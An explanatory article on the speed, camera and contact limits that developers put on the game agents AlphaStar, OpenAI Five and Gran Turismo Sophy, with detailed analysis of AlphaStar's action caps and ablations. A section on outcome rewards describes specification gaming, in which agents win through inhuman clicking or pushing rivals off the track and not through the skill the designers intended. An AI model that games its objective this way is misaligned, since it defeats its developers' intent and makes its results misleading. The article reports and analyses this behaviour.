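# Fairness and sportsmanship constraints on superhuman game agents

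## Why limit an agent whose job is to win?

Fairness and sportsmanship constraints are limits that developers put on game-playing agents so that a win comes from the skill the developers meant to study. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. An agent connected directly to a video game can issue hundreds of commands a second and read in one step what a human player has to click through. It can also shove opponents aside if that helps it win. Three research teams had to deal with such advantages. Google's AI company DeepMind built AlphaStar for the strategy game StarCraft II, OpenAI built OpenAI Five for the team battle game Dota 2, and Sony AI built Gran Turismo Sophy for the racing game Gran Turismo.

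AlphaStar's developers worried about what a win would prove. StarCraft was designed for people, whose hands and reflexes are slow, and removing those limits "changes the nature of the game", according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Choi (2020), one of the developers, makes the same point in the thesis *AlphaStar* using chess, where changing the time limit changes the research problem even though the pieces move as before. With unlimited time, chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, while a limit of a microsecond makes it a contest in writing efficient code, with almost no room for planning.

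Sony AI's team also had to address how its agent treated other drivers. Racing drivers expect one another to follow an etiquette that no rulebook states exactly, and an agent that wins by ramming other cars violates it.

Developers still argue over such terms. In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a 2026 League of Legends match between the best human team and Grok 5, a model from his company xAI. League of Legends is another game for two teams of five. Under Musk's conditions, the model would see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, and would react and click at human speed, according to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*. Sheep Esports reported that T1, the reigning world champions, had accepted, with the date and details still undecided.

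### How the agents learn

All three agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (such as the positions of nearby units) and returns an action (such as moving or attacking). Its policy, which a neural network computes, gives each possible action a probability based on the observations so far. The agent also receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts the network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Much of the practice comes from self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five played against its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the rest.

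AlphaStar first learned to imitate the players in 971,000 recorded human games, and later training penalised it for departing from that imitation. This bias towards human play is the agent's human prior.

To compare versions of an agent, researchers often use Elo, a rating scale from chess on which the gap between two players predicts how often each wins. With ratings r₁ and r₂, the usual formula is

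P(player 1 beats player 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r₁ − r₂)/400)).

Equal Elo ratings give each player a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead raises that to about 64%, and a 400-point lead to about 91%. Vinyals and colleagues print the formula with e in place of 10, which would give a 100-point lead only a 56% chance, so AlphaStar's Elo gaps are safer to read as a ranking than as exact odds.

An ablation measures a component's effect by removing or changing it. In one AlphaStar ablation, run in a simplified setting, an agent that used no human data had a test Elo of 149, compared with 1,540 for the version that used human data in every way the team had devised. Researchers can measure the effect of a fairness constraint the same way, by comparing the agent's performance with and without the limit.

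### The three games

In StarCraft II, two players each build up an economy and an army, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Players distinguish macro, the economic and strategic decisions such as what to build and when to expand, from micro, the fine control of single units in a fight. Fog of war hides any enemy unit that a player's own units cannot see. The screen shows one part of the map in detail, the camera view, beside a small overview of the whole map. A player who is watching a battle is not watching the base at home, so players have to ration their attention as well as their money.

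In Dota 2, two teams of five compete on a square map with bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and collects gold to make that hero stronger. A team wins by destroying the central structure in the enemy base. Fog of war applies here too, though teammates share what they see. A game lasts around 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five made roughly 20,000 decisions in that time. The agent's mechanical advantage lay partly in perception. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that it received all the information available to it at every step, whereas a person has to click on different parts of the map and display to find the same information.

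Gran Turismo closely simulates the physics of real cars, and the same physics applies to the agent, Sophy, and to human drivers. Sophy cannot brake harder than a human, but it can learn more precisely when to brake. The difficulty, which does not arise in chess or Go, is contact between cars. Light accidental contact is common and acceptable. For anything worse, human stewards review the incident and decide who, if anyone, deserves a penalty, which forces the offender to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) explains that the rules are ambiguous and stewards weigh a good deal of context. If a human driver brakes a fraction of a second early for a difficult corner, an agent that is following closely and expects perfect braking runs into the back of the car and is penalized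 for the other driver's imprecision.

### What a reward for winning leaves open

An outcome-only reward is a training signal that depends only on the result. AlphaStar's main reward took this form: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, all of it at the end of the game. Leave draws aside, and an agent that wins with probability p can expect a reward of

p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

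The expected reward depends only on p, the probability of winning. Raising p from 50% to 60% increases the expected reward from 0 to 0.2 whether the agent does it through a new strategy or faster clicking, so training on this reward doesn't favor the strategy.

An agent may learn precise clicking before it learns strategy, because slightly better control of a unit helps straight away, while many strategies don't help until they are complete. Choi gives the example of an attack with Banshees, aircraft that can turn invisible. The player has to scout the opponent's defences, construct a series of buildings, produce the aircraft, research invisibility and then control the aircraft well. If any step is missing, the player is worse off than if they had never tried the plan. An agent that explores by small random variations is unlikely to find the whole sequence, which is one reason AlphaStar's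 developers relied on human games.

Specification gaming occurs when an agent scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Inhuman clicking is a mild case. The agent is rewarded for winning and does win, so a developer who only wanted the strongest possible program would have no complaint. It is a problem when the designers intended the agent to win by making better decisions or, as Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* put it, by out-thinking human opponents and not just out-clicking them.

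More detailed rewards do not solve the problem on their own. OpenAI Five's reward also counted things like resources gathered and characters lost, and Sophy earned reward for progress around the track. These signals help an agent learn because they arrive sooner than the final result. But they do not measure whether a human could physically have made the same moves, or whether the agent gained a place by pushing another car off the road.

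### Speed, and why it was not enough

A player's speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM), which reflects how quickly the player can tap a keyboard and click a mouse (MIT Technology Review, *StarCraft pros are ready to battle AI*). StarCraft professionals make more than 300 actions a minute (Scientific American), and the best can reach 600 (BBC, *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*).

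Programs passed those rates long before they could play well. In 2017 the professional Song Byung-gu played four StarCraft bots, one of which performed 19,000 actions a minute, more than thirty times the top human rate. Song beat all four in a total of 27 minutes, and the longest game lasted just over ten. According to Vinyals and colleagues, no StarCraft bot before AlphaStar had beaten a professional or even a high-level casual player, although the most successful ones issued tens of thousands of actions a minute or viewed the entire map at once. Most of these bots combined hand-written rules with other techniques. DeepMind (2019) noted that the best earlier results also depended on hand-crafting major parts of the system or restricting the rules of the game.

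Speed does not make up for bad decisions, but it can still be a problem in an agent whose decisions are good. When two players have similar judgement, a few seconds of perfect unit control may decide the game, and the result alone is not enough to tell whether judgement or control won it. Extreme abilities also make some strategies useless. A player who attacks in two places at once is counting on the opponent being unable to attend to both, which does not work against an agent that sees and commands everything at the same time.

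APM, or actions per minute, is a crude measure. It counts repeated clicks that change nothing, so StarCraft II also reports EPM, effective actions per minute, which leaves out actions the game counts as redundant. An average of either kind can hide a few seconds of very fast action. Among the human players in AlphaStar's test games, those playing Zerg, one of the game's three races, averaged 205 effective actions a minute but reached 1,259 at the 99.9th percentile. A cap on the average would therefore do little to limit a player in the moments that decide a battle. Even a full record of the rates would leave out mouse accuracy, the share of actions that go into combat and the handling of the camera, which all matter, as AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out.

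Reaction delay is the time between an event in the game and the agent's action in response. It is separate from how often the agent acts, since a player can act rarely and still react at once. It also differs from the interval between decisions. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames a second, or once every 133 milliseconds, but its reaction delay also depended on how long it took to turn an observation into an action.

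### Two places to put a constraint

A developer can build a constraint into the agent's reward or into its interface, the protocol through which the agent receives observations and sends actions. An interface limit restricts what the agent can observe or do, and the agent cannot break it, however much doing so would help. AlphaStar, for example, could execute at most 22 non-duplicate actions in a five-second window.

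A reward penalty leaves the unwanted action available and attaches a cost to it. Sophy's developers, for instance, deducted reward when the agent collided with another car. In its simplest form, the agent then maximises the expected value of

R − λC,

where R is the reward for racing well, C counts the unwanted acts and λ is the price of each. If a nudge in a corner costs 1 unit and gains the agent 3 units' worth of track position, the policy with the highest score includes the nudge. The developer can raise λ, but too high a price may leave an agent that backs away from fair contests as well as foul ones.

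### How far "superhuman" applies

The word "superhuman" fits the three agents unevenly. It fits Sophy best, at least over a single lap. On the track where the best humans came closest to it, Sophy's average lap time roughly equalled the fastest lap recorded by any of more than 17,700 players. Racing in traffic was harder, and in July 2021 a team of four Sophy cars lost 86 points to 70 against four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers. After further development, it won the October rematch 104 to 52. Pandemic travel rules had limited the human side to players from Japan.

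OpenAI Five beat Dota 2's reigning world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019, but under restricted rules. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but the agent supported only 17. Its developers also removed the items that let one player control several units at once. When OpenAI then opened the agent to the public, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Its wins include 3,140 games that opponents abandoned.

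The final version of AlphaStar, which played under tighter limits, was not superhuman in this sense. It ranked above 99.8% of the rated players on StarCraft II's European server and won 61 of its last 90 rated games there, but it did not beat the best player in the world. Dave Churchill, a researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, called it the strongest StarCraft system to date but told Scientific American that it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

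## What did the first AlphaStar's speed limits allow?

AlphaStar first beat professional StarCraft players in December 2018. It won five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch on 12 December and, after another week of training, five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz on 19 December. DeepMind kept the results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019, during which MaNa played one more game, against a new version of the agent, and won.

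The five wins over MaNa are better evidence of AlphaStar's strength than the five over TLO. In every game, both sides played the Protoss race on the same map. TLO normally plays Zerg, although DeepMind described him as good enough at Protoss for Grandmaster, the top league on the game's public servers. MaNa specialised in Protoss and was one of the ten strongest Protoss players. Both men faced a different agent in each game, so a weakness that MaNa noticed in one game might not exist in the next. DeepMind had trained a league of agents against one another for 14 days and given some of them extra incentives, such as a reward for building a particular unit, so that they would develop different strategies.

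The ten winning agents could see far more of the game at once than a person can. They received a list of every unit on the map that was not hidden by fog of war, with its position, health and available actions. They gave orders by specifying units and coordinates. A human player has to move the camera to a battle, select the right units with the mouse and click in the right place, whereas AlphaStar did not use any actions to look around and could not misclick.

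Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who wrote about the matches soon afterwards, gives an example of how this helped AlphaStar. In one game, MaNa built Dark Templar, attackers that are invisible apart from a faint shimmer on the screen. A busy player can easily miss the shimmer, but the data AlphaStar received marked where the units were. AlphaStar started building detectors the instant the Dark Templar came into range, which Irpan thought was faster than a human could have reacted.

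### Four caps and a delay

DeepMind did limit the agents' speed. Its developers explained how in answers to questions on Reddit, which Irpan summarised. They had set four caps on APM, each over a different length of time, and the system ignored any action that went over a cap. A cap of r actions per minute over a window of w seconds permits

n = r × w / 60

actions in that window, which gives the following allowances.

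| Window | Cap (APM) | Actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The limits allowed higher rates over shorter windows, so an agent could act slowly most of the time and very fast in a fight. Suppose it takes 90 actions in 45 seconds (120 APM) and then fights a 15-second battle. The limits let it take 50 actions in the first five seconds of the battle and another 50 in the remaining ten. It would then average 190 APM for the minute, well below a professional's average, but 400 APM during the battle and 600 APM in the battle's first five seconds.

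A burst also only slightly reduced how fast the agent could act for the rest of the minute. After using 50 actions in five seconds, it still had 250 for the remaining 55 seconds, or about 273 APM.

No limit covered a period shorter than five seconds. StarCraft II updates about 22 times a second, so an agent that issued one order per update could use its 50 actions in a little over two seconds, at a rate of more than 1,300 APM, and then wait for the window to pass. Irpan suggested adding a cap over about one second. A limit of ten actions in any one second, for example, would still allow 50 actions in five seconds but force the agent to spread them out.

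Viewers of the broadcast saw AlphaStar's APM reach 900 and sometimes 1,500. According to *Did AlphaStar just click faster?*, Aleksi Pietikäinen published a critical analysis within days of the broadcast, in which he measured more than 1,000 APM over five-second periods and more than 1,500 for fractions of a second. The fastest human players can't hold more than 500 APM for longer than a second or two, according to the same source.

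AlphaStar's caps probably worked as written, even though these readings exceed the 600 APM limit. StarCraft II's own counter treats an order with a target, such as an attack or a move, as two actions, while DeepMind's caps counted it as one. An agent that gave 50 targeted orders in five seconds would therefore stay within its cap while the screen showed 1,200 APM. Readings above 1,200 are harder to explain, though a shorter burst within the five-second window could produce them. The caps permitted far more than the phrase "human-level APM" suggested to viewers.

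AlphaStar also had a reaction delay, which DeepMind put at 350 milliseconds on average. The agent observed the game about every 250 milliseconds. Its network then took about 50 milliseconds to choose an action, and communication with the game took another 50. But the network set the wait between observations, so the delay could be shorter than 350 milliseconds. On these figures, AlphaStar could respond in about 100 milliseconds to an event that happened just before an observation.

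### What human APM counts

DeepMind consulted TLO and Blizzard, the company that makes StarCraft II, and took the values for the caps from human statistics. But a human player's APM includes many actions that achieve very little.

The average APM figures were misleading, most plainly for TLO. DeepMind's chart of the matches put AlphaStar at 277, MaNa at 390 and TLO at 678, so the agent appeared to have won while acting less than half as fast as TLO. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a note explaining that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire hot-keys and a key binding that repeatedly added units to groups and removed them. The note also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

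A player who holds down a key can send the same command many times a second. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts points out that modified computer settings can push the rate above 100 repeats a second, or 6,000 APM. Korzekwa examined a ten-second stretch in which Serral, one of the best players in the world, averaged 600 APM. Serral had just finished directing two battles and was turning a large group of larvae into fighting units. About a third of the 100 actions came from holding down a key. That is still difficult, but much easier than making 100 separate, accurate clicks.

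Players also press keys out of habit, perhaps to keep their fingers warm. Korzekwa tried clicking and switching between groups of units for no reason in a game against StarCraft II's built-in opponent. He averaged 130 APM, up from 50 in an ordinary game earlier that day, and thought he had played about equally well in both. He stopped the extra clicking during fights, where it might have hurt his play.

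A cap based on raw human APM is therefore too generous to an agent that does not waste actions. If a player reaches 600 APM for five seconds and 30 of the 50 actions come from a held key, the player has made at most 20 separate decisions. An agent with the same allowance can make 50.

AlphaStar wasted some actions because it had learned from human games. Its developers said that the agents often repeated move orders to no purpose and that their effective rate was lower than their APM. According to Boing Boing, Pietikäinen suspected that DeepMind had wanted a more human-like limit but set loose caps because it could not train the agent out of the useless clicking it had copied. If so, a tight cap would have blocked useful orders along with the useless ones. This is a guess about DeepMind's motives, but it fits the developers' statement on Reddit that agents they trained with very low APM early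 in the project did not control individual units in fights at all.

### Combat speed in the replays

The useful comparison is how fast AlphaStar and human players gave orders in battle. Korzekwa made this comparison using the recordings DeepMind released of all 11 games. A StarCraft II replay is a list of each player's commands that the game can run again, so it records both how fast the players acted and what they did.

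Game 2 against MaNa shows why the second part matters. MaNa was faster than AlphaStar on both measures. He averaged 270 APM over the whole game to AlphaStar's 180, and his highest rate over five seconds was 615 to AlphaStar's 495.

MaNa reached his peak speed early in the game, when little was happening, by switching his selection back and forth between his workers and the building that produces them. Most of those key presses gave no orders. AlphaStar reached its peak speed near the end, in the battle that probably decided the game. As its units moved into MaNa's base, it kept them close together and away from exposed spots, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable defenders and used a special ability to lift others into the air, where they could not fight. Meanwhile, it kept production going at its own base.

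To find out how fast people act in combat, Korzekwa asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals. He collected 51 tournament replays featuring them and analysed 15, after dropping files that no longer opened and games that repeated players, maps or race pairings. For each player he recorded the three highest five-second peaks in speed and noted whether the player was mainly fighting at the time. He then added two to four more five-second stretches of combat per player, and did the same for the five games between AlphaStar and MaNa.

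The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but usually peaked at 200 to 350 during it. A few combat peaks were higher, but they included actions such as training units or clicking repeatedly. Korzekwa could not confidently say that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM from fighting alone. One player won a game with a combat peak of 215 APM.

AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute over five seconds of combat in 14 cases, and in six it stayed above 500 for longer than five seconds. Even in the win where it needed the least speed, its peak was just under 500. Korzekwa found no wasted clicks in these bursts. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to substantially influence the match, and that speed was probably the main reason it won.

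These results also suggest that the caps were too high for combat. The five-second limit of 600 APM is close to the highest rates that professionals reached outside combat, but roughly double their usual peak in combat. The comparison is approximate, because Korzekwa's software may not count actions exactly as DeepMind's did.

Korzekwa acknowledged weaknesses in his method. He is not an expert player and had to judge by eye whether someone was mainly fighting. His software sometimes placed events a few seconds off, which matters when the windows are only five seconds long. Fifteen games is also a small sample, and he may have missed faster players, although he looked for the fastest he could find. Such errors could shift individual figures, but they would have to be large and mostly in one direction to close the gap between 200–350 and 500.

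### DeepMind's defence

In January 2019, DeepMind said AlphaStar won because it made better large-scale and small-scale strategic decisions, not because of its click rate, reaction time or view of the whole map.

Part of this defence is strong, because much faster bots had never come near professional level, so AlphaStar must have been doing something they could not. Irpan adds that controlling units in battle requires judgement as well as speed, because a player has to keep deciding whether to advance or retreat based on the units present, who holds the better position and where the rest of the enemy army might be. Irpan was impressed by how well AlphaStar made these decisions, and both professionals praised the agents' strategies.

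Game 4 against MaNa shows how hard it is to separate tactics from control. AlphaStar had built a large force of Stalkers, mobile units that can teleport short distances. MaNa had Immortals, heavier units that normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar divided its Stalkers into three groups, attacked from different sides and pulled damaged units out of the fight, gradually destroying all the Immortals. It showed good tactics in timing each group's attack, but carrying out the plan required precise control in three places at once. Irpan suspected that relying so heavily on Stalkers might work only for a player with superhuman control.

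MaNa attributed AlphaStar's wins to its mechanics. When a Reddit user asked whether decisions or mechanics had mattered more, he replied that the games had contained few crucial decisions and that AlphaStar had won whenever the two armies were of similar size. One reader of the AI Impacts article objected to the distinction, arguing that thinking faster is part of what makes a professional better than an amateur.

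DeepMind's speed figures support its case less well. Average APM is a poor measure of bursts, as DeepMind conceded in a later note. DeepMind also observed that the agents shifted their attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much like TLO and MaNa. But the agents could keep watching the previous place after shifting attention, which a person cannot do.

An ablation with tighter caps would have tested the claim about click rate most directly. DeepMind reported no such experiment in January 2019, but it did run an ablation on the whole-map view by training an agent that had to use a camera.

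### The game with a camera

The new agent saw detailed information only for the part of the map on its screen, and it could give orders only within that area. It had to decide when and where to move the camera, as a human does. It still received lists of units instead of an image.

DeepMind trained two agents for seven days against the existing league, one with the camera and one with the whole-map view. The camera agent became almost as strong as the other, so the whole-map view gave little advantage by rating. The camera agent's rating on DeepMind's internal leaderboard was above 7,000 on the scale that Blizzard uses to match players, while DeepMind had estimated the agents that beat MaNa in December at just under 7,000.

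MaNa beat a prototype of the camera agent during the January broadcast, in front of tens of thousands of viewers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*. The agent began well, but MaNa then flew a transport carrying Immortals to the edge of its base, and the agent brought its whole army home to defend. He withdrew the transport, waited for the army to leave and came back. The agent kept responding the same way, which gave MaNa time to build an army that the agent's Stalkers could not beat.

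Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss:

- The agent could not cope with the added work of controlling a camera.
- It had not trained for long enough.
- AlphaStar's agents had always had flaws that a skilled player could find within a few games, and by the sixth game MaNa had found one.

He thought the camera and the short training were the more likely causes. The camera agent seemed worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less likely to split its army. It had to remember what was happening elsewhere, which the earlier agents could see. It had also trained for only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. The agents that played TLO had trained for about as long as the camera agent, and in DeepMind's league they lost 94% of their games against the ones that later played MaNa.

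DeepMind's ratings are evidence against both explanations, since the camera agent was rated as highly as the December winners despite its camera and shorter training. But the ratings came from games between agents. If no agent in the league harassed its opponents the way MaNa did, the camera agent could have earned a high rating without learning to defend against such harassment. The December agents might have had the same gap in their training, but MaNa had not tried the tactic on them.

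David Silver, one of AlphaStar's lead researchers, also said it was hard to tell whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training or the opponents the agent had met. A single game cannot settle the question, because an agent good enough to beat MaNa four times out of five would still have a 20% chance of losing it. For AlphaStar's next public test, later in 2019, DeepMind kept the camera and tightened the action limits, under what it called "professionally approved conditions".

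## How was the later AlphaStar limited, and what did the limits cost?

Critics had called AlphaStar's first matches unfair because of the agent's speed and precision, and DeepMind restricted its reflexes before letting it onto the public servers, Scientific American reported. The next public test took place on Battle.net, the online service where StarCraft II players find opponents. In July 2019, players on the European server could agree to face the agent. Blizzard said in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that AlphaStar would play anonymously, so players would not know which of their matches were against it.

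Vinyals and colleagues published the results in October 2019. They had worked out the new limits with professional players and Blizzard employees. Choi, who worked on AlphaStar's interface, argues that an agent's interface should be human-like, expressive enough to capture the game's complexity, and learnable by a neural network. These demands can conflict. A list of units with coordinates suits a network far better than a screen and mouse, but it is less like what a person uses. Several of the advantages AlphaStar kept come from the compromise between these demands.

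### The action cap

A monitoring layer, software between the agent and the game, executed at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window. The earlier agents that beat MaNa could take up to 50 actions in the same time.

The new cap works out at 22 × 12 = 264 actions a minute, which sounds slower than a professional. But the cap and the game's APM counter measure different things. A single agent action could select some units, choose an ability and pick a target, as DeepMind explained in a footnote to its announcement. StarCraft II counts that as up to three actions, so the cap allowed as much as

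264 × 3 = 792 APM

on the game's own counter. Camera movements worked the other way. Each one used up one of the 22 actions, although the game leaves camera movements out of APM. An agent that looked around four times in five seconds therefore had 18 actions left for orders.

The cap applied only to non-duplicate actions, which loosened it a little. Every AlphaStar action included a setting for whether to repeat it, and the repeats presumably did not count toward the cap. Human players get a similar effect by holding down a key.

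Like the earlier caps, this one allowed bursts, since an agent could use all 22 actions in one second and then wait for four. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun (*I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*) that DeepMind also set caps over longer windows to keep the average rate reasonable. Those caps don't prevent a one-second burst. A per-second cap would, and Blizzard told players that there was one, but the paper gives a figure only for the five-second window.

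### The camera

AlphaStar's camera covered a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units, and the agent had to use an action to move it. Vinyals and colleagues wanted this to create an "economy of attention", in which the agent has to choose what to look at.

The camera restricted the agent's information more than its orders. When one of the agent's own units could see an enemy unit outside the camera view, the agent learned the enemy unit's owner and position, but not its type or health. A person gets about the same information from the coloured dots on the overview map.

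The camera also limited what the agent knew about invisible units. The December agents could read the positions of MaNa's Dark Templar from their data anywhere on the map. The later agent received an entry for an invisible unit only when the camera was pointing at it, and most of the unit's details stayed hidden unless the agent had a detector nearby. A player who sent invisible units to a base that AlphaStar was not watching might now surprise it.

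Some orders, such as constructing a building, required a target inside the camera view, but according to the paper, AlphaStar could give many others to distant places. Vinyals described a stricter rule to Rock Paper Shotgun, saying that the agent could not act outside its camera view at all.

### Processing and waiting

Two delays slowed AlphaStar's reactions. One was a lag of about 110 milliseconds between the game producing an observation and carrying out the agent's response, caused by network latency and the time the agent needed to process the observation and choose an action. This lag occurred only in real-time play against people, not during training.

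AlphaStar set the longer delay itself by choosing, with every action, how long to wait before its next observation. The wait averaged 370 milliseconds but sometimes lasted several seconds, and AlphaStar could not react to anything that happened during it.

The average reaction time depends on how these waits vary. If an event happens at a random moment and W is the length of a wait, the expected delay in milliseconds is

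110 + E[W²] / (2 × E[W]),

where E stands for the average. If every wait lasted exactly 370 milliseconds, AlphaStar would respond after 295 milliseconds on average, and always between 110 and 480. Uneven waits make the average longer, because an event is more likely to fall in a long wait than in a short one. If half the waits lasted 100 milliseconds and half lasted 640, the average wait would still be 370 but the expected delay would rise to about 394.

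DeepMind had quoted a delay of 350 milliseconds for the December agents, calculated by adding the full wait to the processing time. The same sum for the later agent gives 480, so it reacted more slowly than its predecessors. However, only 110 of those milliseconds were imposed, and the agent controlled the rest. It could have learned to observe more often during battles, so that it reacted quickly then and waited longer in quiet periods. The published averages cover whole games, so they cannot be used to check whether AlphaStar did this.

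### Advantages that remained

The new interface still let AlphaStar do several things better than a person can:

- **Selecting units.** The agent could select any set of its own units anywhere on the map. A person has to find them on the screen or assign them to a numbered group beforehand.
- **Aiming at distant places.** AlphaStar chose targets on a grid of 256 by 256 points that covered the whole map. This made it more accurate than a person outside the camera view, but less accurate inside it. Vinyals put its precision at about half the width of a mid-sized unit.
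- **Reading the screen.** The agent received exact data on things that people have to infer or remember, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades, how soon that unit can attack again, and units hidden behind other units.
- **Switching between tasks.** A computer can carry out completely different actions on consecutive steps of the game with no loss of precision.

TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that exact data might let AlphaStar work out, for example, that it has the advantage when an army of 32 units meets one of 31. He considered such cases marginal, since people are good at judging who will win a fight.

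Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge the agent's advantages in selection and aiming, but say that it did not seem to exploit them. They attribute this to the human prior, since the people AlphaStar learned from could not select units across the whole map. This is plausible, but their evidence is a professional player's judgement, not a count of how often the agent selected or targeted units outside its view. A human prior is also a weaker safeguard than an interface limit, because an agent can still learn to use an inhuman action if it gains enough from it.

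### Agents trained under different caps

DeepMind tested the action cap with an ablation of the kind missing in January 2019. It trained separate agents with caps from zero to twice the normal one, plus an agent with no cap. It then rated each agent in 11,000 games against a fixed set of test opponents. The last column below gives the chance that the agent with the normal cap would beat each of the others.

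| Cap, relative to the normal one | Actions per 5 seconds | Test Elo | Normal-cap agent's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | 84% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 62% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 50% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | – |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 63% |
| No cap | unlimited | 1,392 | 64% |

These percentages come from an approximation that Vinyals and colleagues print beside their Elo formula,

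P(player 1 beats player 2) ≈ Φ((r₁ − r₂)/400),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the agent with no cap, the gap is 1,540 − 1,392 = 148 points, and Φ(0.37) is about 64%. The main formula in the paper gives 59% for the same gap, and the usual chess formula gives 70%. All three make the agent with the normal cap a moderate favourite.

Only very tight caps on actions clearly weakened AlphaStar. Halving the cap lowered its rating by only four points, which is within the error of a rating based on 11,000 games. Even with 10% of the normal cap, which allowed about one action every two seconds, the agent rated far above the Elite bot, a scripted opponent that comes with StarCraft II and scored 603 on the same scale. AlphaStar evidently did not need many actions to beat a weak opponent.

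Loosening the cap also made the agents weaker, which the researchers did not expect. They suggest that agents allowed more actions may focus on refining their control of individual units instead of learning a wider range of strategies, but the ratings alone can't confirm this.

The choice of opponents could also explain part of the drop. In this experiment, agents trained against current and past versions of themselves, so an agent with no cap presumably practised against opponents as fast as itself. The test opponents came from other training runs, mostly from AlphaStar's main league, where the normal cap applied. The uncapped agent may therefore have trained for a faster game than the one DeepMind tested it in.

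The result comes from a limited experiment, in which all the agents played Protoss against Protoss on a single map and trained for only 10 billion steps. AlphaStar's system processed about 50,000 steps a second and used its data twice, so that is roughly two to five days of training, compared with 44 days for the agents that played on Battle.net. An agent that perfects its unit control first might learn strategy later in a longer run. The experiment also left out exploiters, which AlphaStar's full league used to find weaknesses in the main agents. Adding exploiters raised the normal agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824, and they might have helped an uncapped agent even more by punishing a narrow style of play.

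The ablation therefore does not settle how much speed helped against human players, which people had asked after the matches against MaNa. A cap of 44 actions in five seconds is close to the 50 that the December agents had, so the result is some evidence that a looser cap does not produce a better agent in a short training run. But the test opponents were other programs, which could also control their units precisely. Extra speed might help more against human players, who lack that precision. DeepMind did not test this directly by having an uncapped version of the later agent play people on Battle.net.

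In another test, DeepMind had a version of AlphaStar trained only to imitate human games, without reinforcement learning, play itself with and without various caps. Vinyals and colleagues report that the normal cap of 22 actions in five seconds did not reduce its chance of winning. The agent had learned from the top 22% of players and played roughly as they did, so it hardly ever needed more actions than the cap allowed.

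### What the camera cost

The camera had a clearer effect on performance. DeepMind trained two agents to imitate human Protoss players, one with the camera and one without, and had both play the Elite bot. The agent with the camera won 87% of its games and the agent without it won 96%. The camera roughly tripled the share of games the agent failed to win, from 4% to 13%.

After the first round of imitation, DeepMind trained the agent further on 16,000 games won by players with ratings above 6,200. This raised its success against the Elite bot from 87% to 96% in Protoss games. Removing the camera happened to produce the same increase in a separate experiment in the same paper, so against this opponent it helped about as much as the extra training on very strong players' games.

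The experiment doesn't measure how much the camera weakened the finished AlphaStar. Neither agent had been trained with reinforcement learning, which lets an agent practise moving the camera and learn which parts of the map to watch. In DeepMind's January comparison, both agents had that training, and the one with the camera was almost as strong as the other. The Elite bot may also be a poor test of divided attention. Good human players deliberately attack in several places at once, and if the bot does not, the camera might be a greater handicap against people.

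DeepMind tested delays only in a stripped-down imitation agent. Adding what Vinyals and colleagues call "action delays" raised that agent's win rate against the Elite bot from 0% to 7%. The term presumably refers to the agent's choice of how long to wait. If so, that choice helped the agent and was not just a handicap. DeepMind reported no test of how much the 110-millisecond processing delay hurt an agent trained without it.

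### Speed against human opponents

Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar's peak action rates as substantially lower than those of humans. Their figures, taken from StarCraft II's own counters in the Battle.net games, support this, but the average rates are less favourable to the claim that AlphaStar was slower.

| Race and player | Average APM | Average EPM | EPM at 99.9th percentile | Maximum EPM |
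|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, AlphaStar | 200 | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran, humans | 260 | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss, AlphaStar | 205 | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss, humans | 234 | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg, AlphaStar | 259 | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg, humans | 317 | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar had a lower average APM than its human opponents with every race, but a higher average EPM, because it wasted fewer actions. When it played Protoss, about 91% of its actions were effective, compared with 71% for the humans, so its APM was 12% lower than theirs but its EPM was 13% higher.

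The Protoss agent, however, peaked at 587 effective actions per minute (EPM), while the fastest human reading was 1,814. DeepMind admitted that in the first matches, the agents' bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either professional.

Human peaks are a lenient standard, though. A reading of 4,166 EPM is 69 actions a second, almost certainly from a held key. EPM can count every command in a rapid series of identical ones, as long as each is useful.

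Some of AlphaStar's own peaks also look too high for its cap. As Zerg it reached 1,192 APM, although 22 actions in five seconds should register as 792 at most. Two likely reasons are that the game may measure peaks over less than five seconds and that the cap did not count duplicate actions.

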